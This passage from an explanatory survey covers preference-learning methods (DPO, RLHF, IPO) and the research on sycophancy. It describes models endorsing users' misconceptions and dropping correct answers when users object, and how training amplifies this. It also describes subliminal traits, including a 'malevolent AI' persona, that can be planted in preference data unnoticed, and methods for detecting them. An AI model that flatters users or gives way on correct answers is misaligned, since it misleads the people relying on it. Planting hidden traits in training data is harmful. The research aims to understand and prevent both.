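The developer doesn't have to name the shortcut, but how well it predicts the chosen response has to vary between the groups. If correct answers cite sources equally often in every group, favouring citations works equally well in all of them, and the penalty doesn't discourage this.

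## Sycophancy and other traits carried by ordinary-looking pairs (2023 onward)

Agreement with the user can be a spurious feature too. A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's mistaken belief or drops a correct answer because the user objects. It can learn this from visible examples in the preference pairs, if labellers favour responses that share the user's view, but it can also learn it when almost no pair contains an example.

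### Do labellers prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the labeller's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Labellers favoured truthful responses, but they also favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases, which was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

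The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually strong because each was the best of 4,096 samples.

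Choosing the response this reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made two kinds of sycophancy rarer, while reinforcement learning against it made two kinds more common. Reinforcement learning can't have been the only cause of sycophancy, because the language model was already sycophantic before that stage began.

A count of agreeable responses combines agreement with users who are right, which is not a fault, and agreement with users who are wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in three datasets labelled by people. An LLM judge rated how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

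| Claims | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that labellers reward flattery. On Chatbot Arena, however, people voting on answers to their own prompts clearly favoured responses that endorsed their invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained mostly on justified agreement might still learn that agreement is preferred whether or not it is justified.

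The instructions given to AI labellers can introduce the same bias. When the researchers trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, scoring rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

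### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs. They start from the formula for the best policy, which weights each response by e^(r/β). (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Then

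change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ > m₀, or equivalently, when agreement and the weight e^(r/β) have a positive covariance across the reference model's responses.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 55% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 7.4, which raises agreement from 20% to 65%. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same bias would have raised agreement to 0.7%. A model that almost always corrects the belief therefore has some protection against this bias.

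When β is large, the policy moves little, and agreement grows if agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections. When β is small, the highest-scoring responses matter most. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine out of ten agreeing responses score −0.1 and the tenth, a very persuasive one, scores 0.3. Agreeing responses are worse on average, and if they start at 20% of all responses, their share falls to 19% with β at 1 but rises to 37% with β at 0.1.

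Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores to the labels on pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response, the only pairs that can create it. If P is the probability that labellers pick the agreeing response in such a pair, the bias is the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this bias is positive.

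A majority of preferences for agreement is not enough to create a bias towards it. If agreeing responses win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, yet their average log-odds of winning are −0.09. Balancing the topics doesn't remove such a bias, because labellers who favour agreement with both climate sceptics and their opponents teach the reward model to reward agreement itself.

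To measure how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The responses that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

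The sign of this gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. On prompts where endorsements scored higher, using a reward model to pick the best of N fresh responses increased sycophancy as N grew, while on the other prompts it reduced sycophancy. This is nearly a mathematical consequence of selecting by reward, but it does show that a gap measured on responses written to order carries over to a model's ordinary responses.

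Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example where 55% of labels favour agreement, λ is 0.1 × log 7.4 = 0.2, which cancels the labellers' bias and returns agreement to 20%. The resulting policy is closer in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce than any other policy that keeps agreement from rising. The penalty does not reduce agreement below the original 20%. It also needs a detector that identifies when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty.

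### Giving way under pressure

Everything described so far depends on someone preferring agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an increase in sycophancy that doesn't seem to require such a preference.

In the study's two-turn test, the model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Every model in the study answers all 1,000 questions correctly at first, so any switch to another option is a mistake. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of exchanges in which the model switches, averaged over the 11 objections.

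Olmo 3 Instruct 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of its DPO data came from two equally sized sources. One paired a chosen response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from the weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and the other used GPT-4.1 to pick the better and worse responses from a pool of models. Training only on the GPT-4.1-judged pairs gave a rate of 21%, while training only on the Qwen3 pairs gave 35% (38.1% in the paper's appendix). Reversing the labels on the Qwen3 pairs gave 0.6%.

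Reversal also cut the model's score on the full MMLU test from 56% to 39%, so it is not a remedy. Part of that drop came from long-winded answers that were cut off before they named an option.

DPO did not have this effect with every dataset. In the official Tülu 3 8B, which was trained on judged pairs of responses from many models, the rate fell from 11% after SFT to 7% after DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but used the two Qwen3 models to generate the responses, the rate rose to 27%.

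None of the 11 objections names another answer. In a separate set of six, the user insists on a particular wrong option. Olmo 3 switched about 97% of the time on these, both before and after DPO. The Tülu model switched less often after training on the Qwen3 pairs, 60% of the time compared with 71% before. The increase therefore occurred with vague objections but not with every kind of pressure.

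The same results cast doubt on the small Qwen model's apparent firmness. It gave way to vague objections only 0.6% of the time, but to a named wrong option 59% of the time, slightly more than the 32B model's 54%. It may often fail to react to vague objections. If so, some of what the student learned from the larger model was to take objections into account, which is useful when the first answer is wrong, but the test includes no such cases.

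### The ratio between the two writers

To find out what determines the student's rate, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on the same prompts, using different pairs of writers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They measured each writer's rate on the two-turn test and took the log of the ratio of the chosen writer's rate to the rejected writer's. The student's rate before this training was 12.5%. Some results from the paper's appendix are below.

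| Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Log-ratio | Student after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
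| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Across all the students, the log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The chosen writer's own level of sycophancy mattered less. Llama 3.1 8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, but it produced a less sycophantic student as the chosen writer because the model that wrote the rejected responses was sycophantic too.

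Model size could also explain the result, since the larger Qwen3 and Llama models are mostly more sycophantic. The two OLMo 2 models are the best check on this because the smaller one is more sycophantic. Using the smaller model's responses as the chosen ones gave the higher rate of sycophancy in the student, which the log-ratio predicts and size does not. The difference is six points in one model family, so this is encouraging but not conclusive. Many of the same models also wrote the responses for the 15 students, so the correlation is less secure than it would be with 15 independent results.

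Six other losses that train on both good and bad responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) all raised the rate at which the student gives way at least as high as DPO did. Two of those figures are less reliable, because the IPO model gave no readable second answer in 27% of exchanges and one of the APO models gave none in 49%. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half of DPO's increase. SFT moves the student towards Qwen3 32B, which gives way only 14% of the time, while DPO pushes it further in the direction that separates the two writers, as it did with bold headings.

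### How a difference can be learned when no pair shows it

Suppose someone mixes up the two responses in a pair and asks which one came from the chosen writer, C, and which from the rejected writer, R. The best guess depends on how readily each writer would have produced each text. The probability of guessing correctly has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with the score

r(x, y) = log(p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x))

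where p_C and p_R are the two writers' probabilities for the response. DPO on such pairs therefore teaches the student to favour whatever C writes more readily than R, regardless of the reason. For a prompt in which the user objects vaguely, giving way would score log(13.6 / 0.6) = 3.1 and holding firm would score log(86.4 / 99.4) = −0.1. This is why Blank and colleagues used the log-ratio.

The formula doesn't explain how the student learns this from a dataset with hardly any objections in it. It can do so only if the difference between the writers leaves traces in their answers to ordinary prompts. These traces can be too faint to see in any one pair. Suppose each pair pushes the student about 1 unit towards or away from giving way, almost at random, but with an average of 0.02 units towards it. After 1,000 pairs, the systematic push adds up to 20 units, which is smaller than the random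 variation of about 32. After 100,000 pairs, it adds up to 2,000 units, against random variation of about 316.

The student's rate rose with dataset size, which is consistent with this. With 10,000 stronger-over-weaker pairs, the rate was 14%, barely above its starting point. It was 27% with 50,000 pairs and 33% with 100,000.

Lecture notes from MIT similarly describe weak correlations that add up across a dataset, and suggest that such data mostly amplify tendencies the model already has. Before DPO, Olmo 3 already gave way to some objections, including nearly all that named an answer.

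Nobody has identified the traces. They might involve tone, or willingness to do what the user says. An objection such as "Correct yourself immediately" is also an instruction, so a student model that has learned to follow instructions more closely might obey it.

### Looking for the responsible pairs

Blank and colleagues searched the data for visible sycophancy and found almost none. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and none showed the model abandoning a right answer. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels should have learned to favour correcting false premises, so the bias that Shapira and colleagues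 describe does not explain the increase.

Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs barely changed Olmo 3's sycophancy either. The researchers chose the pairs using a method from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which flags pairs whose effect inside the model resembles the unwanted change. The method had worked better on OLMo 2 7B, after DPO made that model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing 30,000 flagged pairs eliminated 63% of that behaviour.

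That failure is less surprising given how few pairs can produce the effect. About 75,000 random stronger-over-weaker pairs were enough to match the released DPO model. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from that half of the data, 65,000 would have remained. To succeed, the filter would have had to remove pairs that were much more influential than random ones, and apparently few such pairs existed. In another test, training on the 25,000 pairs judged most likely to cause sycophancy produced students at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

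The difficulty also arises with other behaviours and in SFT. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post about Olmo 3's SFT data, reports that several standard methods for choosing which examples to remove did no better than random removal for most behaviours.

### Traits unrelated to the data

In 2026, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* showed that subsets of ordinary preference datasets can carry traits that, unlike sycophancy, have no apparent connection to their content. Models trained on such subsets acquired particular preferences, took on a different persona or replied in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. The same subset had the same effect on models with different architectures. Someone could therefore plant a trait in a dataset without writing any suspicious responses, and a reviewer who read the pairs one by one would probably miss it.

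A labeller's preferences can also pass to a model through the labels alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of it told to love a certain animal supplied the preference labels. After DPO, the neutral model leaned towards that animal in multiple-choice questions, or away from it if the labels were reversed. The effect was weak for one of the three animals and not always specific to the labeller's animal.

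Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in GRPO, where the judge scores responses instead of picking winners. They established transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The effect was small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by a few per cent, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family. An unrelated judge may therefore reduce this particular risk, but it would not have prevented the sycophancy in Olmo 3, whose data came from Qwen models.

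### How well detection works

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested a way to find such traits before training on the data. Their method searches for a written instruction that would by itself make a model favour the chosen responses over the rejected ones. An auditing model reads the instruction and makes five guesses about how the data would change a model's behaviour. Another model then checks whether any guess matches the planted trait.

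They tried this on data selected to make models sycophantic or malicious, running three searches on each of five models. For almost every model, at least one search produced an instruction that usually led the auditor to identify the trait. One recovered instruction told the model to imagine being "a malevolent AI". On random preference data, the auditor almost never named either trait.

A developer with an unknown dataset would have a harder task, because some searches failed and there is no way to tell in advance which will succeed. The recovered instructions also contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one of the sycophantic instructions. Most importantly, the researchers built these datasets to carry one strong trait, and a single instruction may capture only the most prominent effect of ordinary data. They have not yet applied the method to an accidental case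 like Olmo 3's.

Audits of ordinary data have found unintended effects. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 preference data improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Ai2, the institute that trained Olmo 3, notes that the audit required the preference data and intermediate models as well as the finished model. Many developers don't publish their preference data or intermediate models.

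A developer who knows which models wrote the responses can take an easier precaution. Blank and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge choose from a large pool. Running the two-turn test on both Qwen3 models before generating any data would have revealed the 23-fold difference between them, but such a test detects only the traits that someone thinks to measure.

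## What the training objective guarantees (2023 onward)

A model can become more sycophantic, or start writing 81 bold sections, even as the DPO loss falls as intended. A low loss guarantees something about the trained model, but less than a developer usually wants to know.

Wills and colleagues stated the guarantee precisely, using a measure called contextual preference accuracy. A policy gets a pair right if it has raised the odds of the preferred response over the other one, compared with the reference model, and half right if the odds have not changed. Minimising the DPO loss, averaged over all the pairs a data source could produce, also maximises this accuracy. If labellers split 73 to 27 on every pair, the highest possible accuracy is 73%, because no policy can agree with both sides, and the lowest possible loss is 0.583.

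Getting close to the minimum also helps:

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 · (loss − lowest possible loss))

At a loss of 0.585, the shortfall is at most 6 points, so accuracy is at least 67%. At 0.60, the shortfall could be 18 points, so accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least 55%. The policy starts at 50%, with a loss of 0.693, so the guarantee is weak until the loss is very near its minimum.

The theorem allows any rule for comparing two responses, but DPO can only compare their scores, which come from a network of limited size. A developer also has only a sample of the population of pairs.

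### Better odds are not better answers

Even with perfect contextual accuracy, a policy can improve the odds of the preferred response and still leave the rejected one more likely. Both responses can also become less likely during training. The responses the model generates may not appear in any of the pairs.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that only forms of win rate meet two conditions for measuring a model: the measure must rise when labellers prefer a response more often, and it must weight each response by how often the model writes it. The DPO loss on a fixed dataset doesn't meet the second condition, so the loss can fall while the win rate also falls. Using fresh responses from the model fixes the weighting, but a lower loss still need not mean a higher win rate, because the loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels rather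 than how often the model's responses win.

In theory, RLHF's objective is more closely connected to win rate, but Zhang and Ranganath found that RLHF fell well short of what the theory predicted. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with four values of β, and the resulting models' win rates against the starting model ranged from 55% to 70%. When they replaced the learned reward model with the same judge that had labelled the data and scored the results, the win rates fell to between 42% and 55%. Across their variants of RLHF, the amount by which training reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

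### How often models rank the chosen response higher

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This measure is stricter than contextual accuracy and doesn't use a reference model.

On test pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 at 7 billion parameters both scored 42%. Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40%. Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability and partly explains these low scores. When each log-probability was divided by the response's length, the four models scored 53% or 54%, barely better than guessing.

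The objective itself permits much higher figures. If a share α of labellers prefer the chosen response, the best policy satisfies

odds of chosen over rejected = reference odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

When β is 0.1 and 73% of raters prefer one response, the optimum multiplies that response's odds against the other by about 21,000, enough to overcome a log-probability lead of 9.9 for the other response. Chen and colleagues computed what the four models would score at this optimum for a range of β, and the median was between 93% and 99% without the length correction.

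In practice, training stops far from that optimum. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, the loss fell steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected its ranking of fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly.

They explain that the loss on a pair must fall below −log σ(βc) before the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, where c is the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen response's under the reference model. The table uses β = 0.1, and its last column gives the pair's weight in the update, σ(−margin), when the model being trained finds the two responses equally likely.

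| Rejected response's lead | Loss needed to flip the ranking | Weight at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

All four pairs start with a weight of 0.5. The pair with a lead of 50 loses almost all its influence long before its ranking would change. *FocalPO* (2025) puts less weight on wrongly ranked pairs, on the grounds that DPO can't correct them.

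These results undermine the common description of DPO as teaching a model to assign higher probability to chosen responses than to rejected ones, but they don't show that the models are bad. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose together with win rate early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. Two of the coauthors, Zhang and Ranganath, later argued that ranking accuracy isn't a sound evaluation because it uses fixed pairs of responses that the model might never generate.

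Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same algebra, but it seems to go too far. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the reference model favours the rejected response so strongly that RLHF's best policy would favour it too. However, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that the two methods have the same best policy whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum. The condition that Yang and colleagues identify determines whether that shared policy ranks a pair correctly, not whether the methods differ. Their remedy adds a constraint that makes the best policy favour the preferred response, which changes RLHF's goal as much as DPO's.

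### What a guarantee about quality requires

There are guarantees about the responses a DPO model writes, but they need more assumptions. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give a known bound on how far DPO falls short of the best policy on the RLHF objective. The shortfall is at most proportional to

√(C · R² · e^(4R) / N)

N is the number of pairs, R is the largest possible true reward (rewards are never negative), and C measures how well the data cover the responses any policy might write. Raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of pairs needed for the same bound by about 218. The bound also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how the labellers choose and that the network can represent the best policy.

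### When no scores fit

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, so A would have to score 0.85 more than B, B 0.85 more than C, and C 0.85 more than A, which is impossible.

If the data compare the three pairs equally often, the DPO loss is lowest, at 0.693, when all the scores are equal. A rule that treated each pair separately could reach 0.611. Equal scores give a contextual accuracy of 50%. Scoring A above B and B above C would raise it to 57%, because that order gets two of the three pairs right. So once the rule has to use scores, minimising the loss no longer guarantees the highest accuracy that scores allow.

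Preferences with a consistent order can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 84% of the time.

Wills and colleagues measure the misfit by adding up log-odds around the triangle:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)

Here f(A, B) is the log of the odds that A beats B. If f is a difference in scores, then f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) is zero. When A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, the sum is 0 if A beats C 84% of the time, 0.85 if A beats C 70% of the time, and 2.54 in the circular case, where C beats A 70% of the time. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random sets of three responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

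If the scores are otherwise unrestricted, the misfit increases the lowest achievable loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the circular example, with three equally likely responses, that upper limit is 0.060 and the exact increase is 0.055. Both figures include random draws that pick the same response twice. Wills and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the increase when scores are within a fixed range, provided that no preference is close to unanimous. Neither a bigger network nor more pairs can remove this error.

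Nobody can yet estimate triangle-curl from an ordinary dataset, and Wills and colleagues leave this to future work. It would presumably require many labels on the same few responses, but Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice.

### Labellers who disagree

Pooled preferences can form a circle even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labellers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

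Pooled preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each group of labellers follows it exactly. Suppose half the labellers care only about accuracy and half only about brevity. The first group scores A 2 points above B and has no preference between B and C. The second has no preference between A and B but scores B 2 points above C. Together they pick A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, so the model predicts that they pick A over C 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 88%.

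Users can also disagree about a single pair of responses in a way that the win rate doesn't show. If 70% of users prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 5 points, A wins 51% of comparisons, but B has the higher average reward. A could also win 51% if all users preferred it very slightly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from pairs alone, without some information about who gave each label.

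### When the model cannot represent the scores

Even if a set of reward scores fits the labellers' choices perfectly, the network may be unable to express those scores. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest scores the network can express, and that which scores count as closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

In their example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising A's probability lowers B's. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third. The table shows the result for β = 10, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, where their analysis applies.

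| Nearly all comparisons are between | A | B | C | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference model) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 |
| A and C | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.969 |
| A and B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 1.017 |
| B and C | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 1.073 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, the labels correctly show that A beats C. The policy fits this by raising A, which makes the best response less likely and leaves the model worse than before training. RLHF with the true rewards would end up almost exactly at the A and B row, whatever the mix of comparisons. (The B and C row has a higher reward, but its KL penalty of 0.13 outweighs the gain of 0.07.)

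This reversal occurs even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and are unlimited in number, the optimisation is exact, and the reference model covers all three responses equally. The kind of coverage that Song and colleagues require is therefore not enough to make DPO succeed. However, the example uses an extremely restricted model, with one parameter for three responses, and doesn't show how often such reversals occur in large models.

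Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra trainable number δ:

−log σ(margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)) + λ · ‖average of δ · ∇log π_ref‖²

The extra numbers account for the part of the reward that the network can't express. The penalty, whose strength is λ, restricts them to reward changes that would not alter the best policy the network can represent. In the example, δ can change C's reward by any amount but must change A's and B's rewards equally. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ absorbs. The policy reaches the RLHF solution regardless of which pairs are most common in the data.

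Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0% on held-out questions. AuxDPO's gain from UltraFeedback is surprisingly large for a general chat dataset. Some of it may have a different cause, since the extra number AuxDPO adds for each response could also reduce the effect of mistaken labels on the model.

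### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised a further problem in 2023, a few months after DPO appeared. If A always beats B, as a right answer always beats a wrong one, the best policy never produces B, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty stops working where the labels look most certain.

When a pair has only a few labels, they can easily all agree even if people in general don't. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all pick A about half the time, and a single labeller's choice is always unanimous. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, every rejected response has lost every comparison it was in. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust here because its reward model, in practice, never fits such labels completely, so its scores stay finite and the penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this unintended protection, though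 stopping training early restores some of it.

They blame the log-odds. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to its log-odds, more than the 0.41 from raising it from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, which can't exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. This leads to a simple loss on pairs, shown here without a constant factor:

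(margin − ½)²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss rises again once the margin passes ½. The table gives the best margin for a pair considered on its own.

| Share who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

If A and B start out equally likely and A is always preferred to B, IPO's optimum gives A a probability of 99.3% when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10. DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 100% in each case.

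Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses only on toy problems with three or four responses. With three responses, DPO drove one that always won towards certainty and one that never won towards zero at every setting of β, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. In the four-response test, one response beat each of the others 75% of the time, and another won 99% of its comparisons with one rival but usually lost to the rest. At a β of 0.1, IPO favoured the first and DPO the second. But if every pair is compared equally often, the scores that minimise DPO's loss rank responses by total wins, which also puts the first response on top. The result may therefore reflect the sampling or the length of training rather than DPO's optimum.

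IPO's protection has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the target is ½ for every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly or vastly better, so training pushes too hard on pairs that are close in quality and too weakly on pairs with a clear difference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between two responses, so the probabilities of both can still drift from their reference values.

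The response IPO favours also depends on which responses the developer samples, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. In the circular example, all three responses win half the time against an even mix of opponents. If C makes up half of the mix and A and B a quarter each, B wins 55% of the time and A 45%, so IPO favours B even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Viano and colleagues deal with the uniform target by adding information to the pairs. Many datasets, including UltraFeedback, come with ratings as well as choices. One of their losses uses the rated gap between the two responses:

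−log σ(margin) + (rated gap − margin)² / 2V

V is small when the developer trusts the ratings and large otherwise. The target is now finite, large for a clear win and small for a near-tie. If the ratings are accurate, the factor e^(4R) disappears from the bound on DPO's shortfall. This loss and a related one had the highest win rates of the methods compared on AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark, averaged over three starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But even when the rated gaps are perfectly accurate, the loss treats a pair of excellent answers and a pair of wrong ones alike if their gaps are the same.
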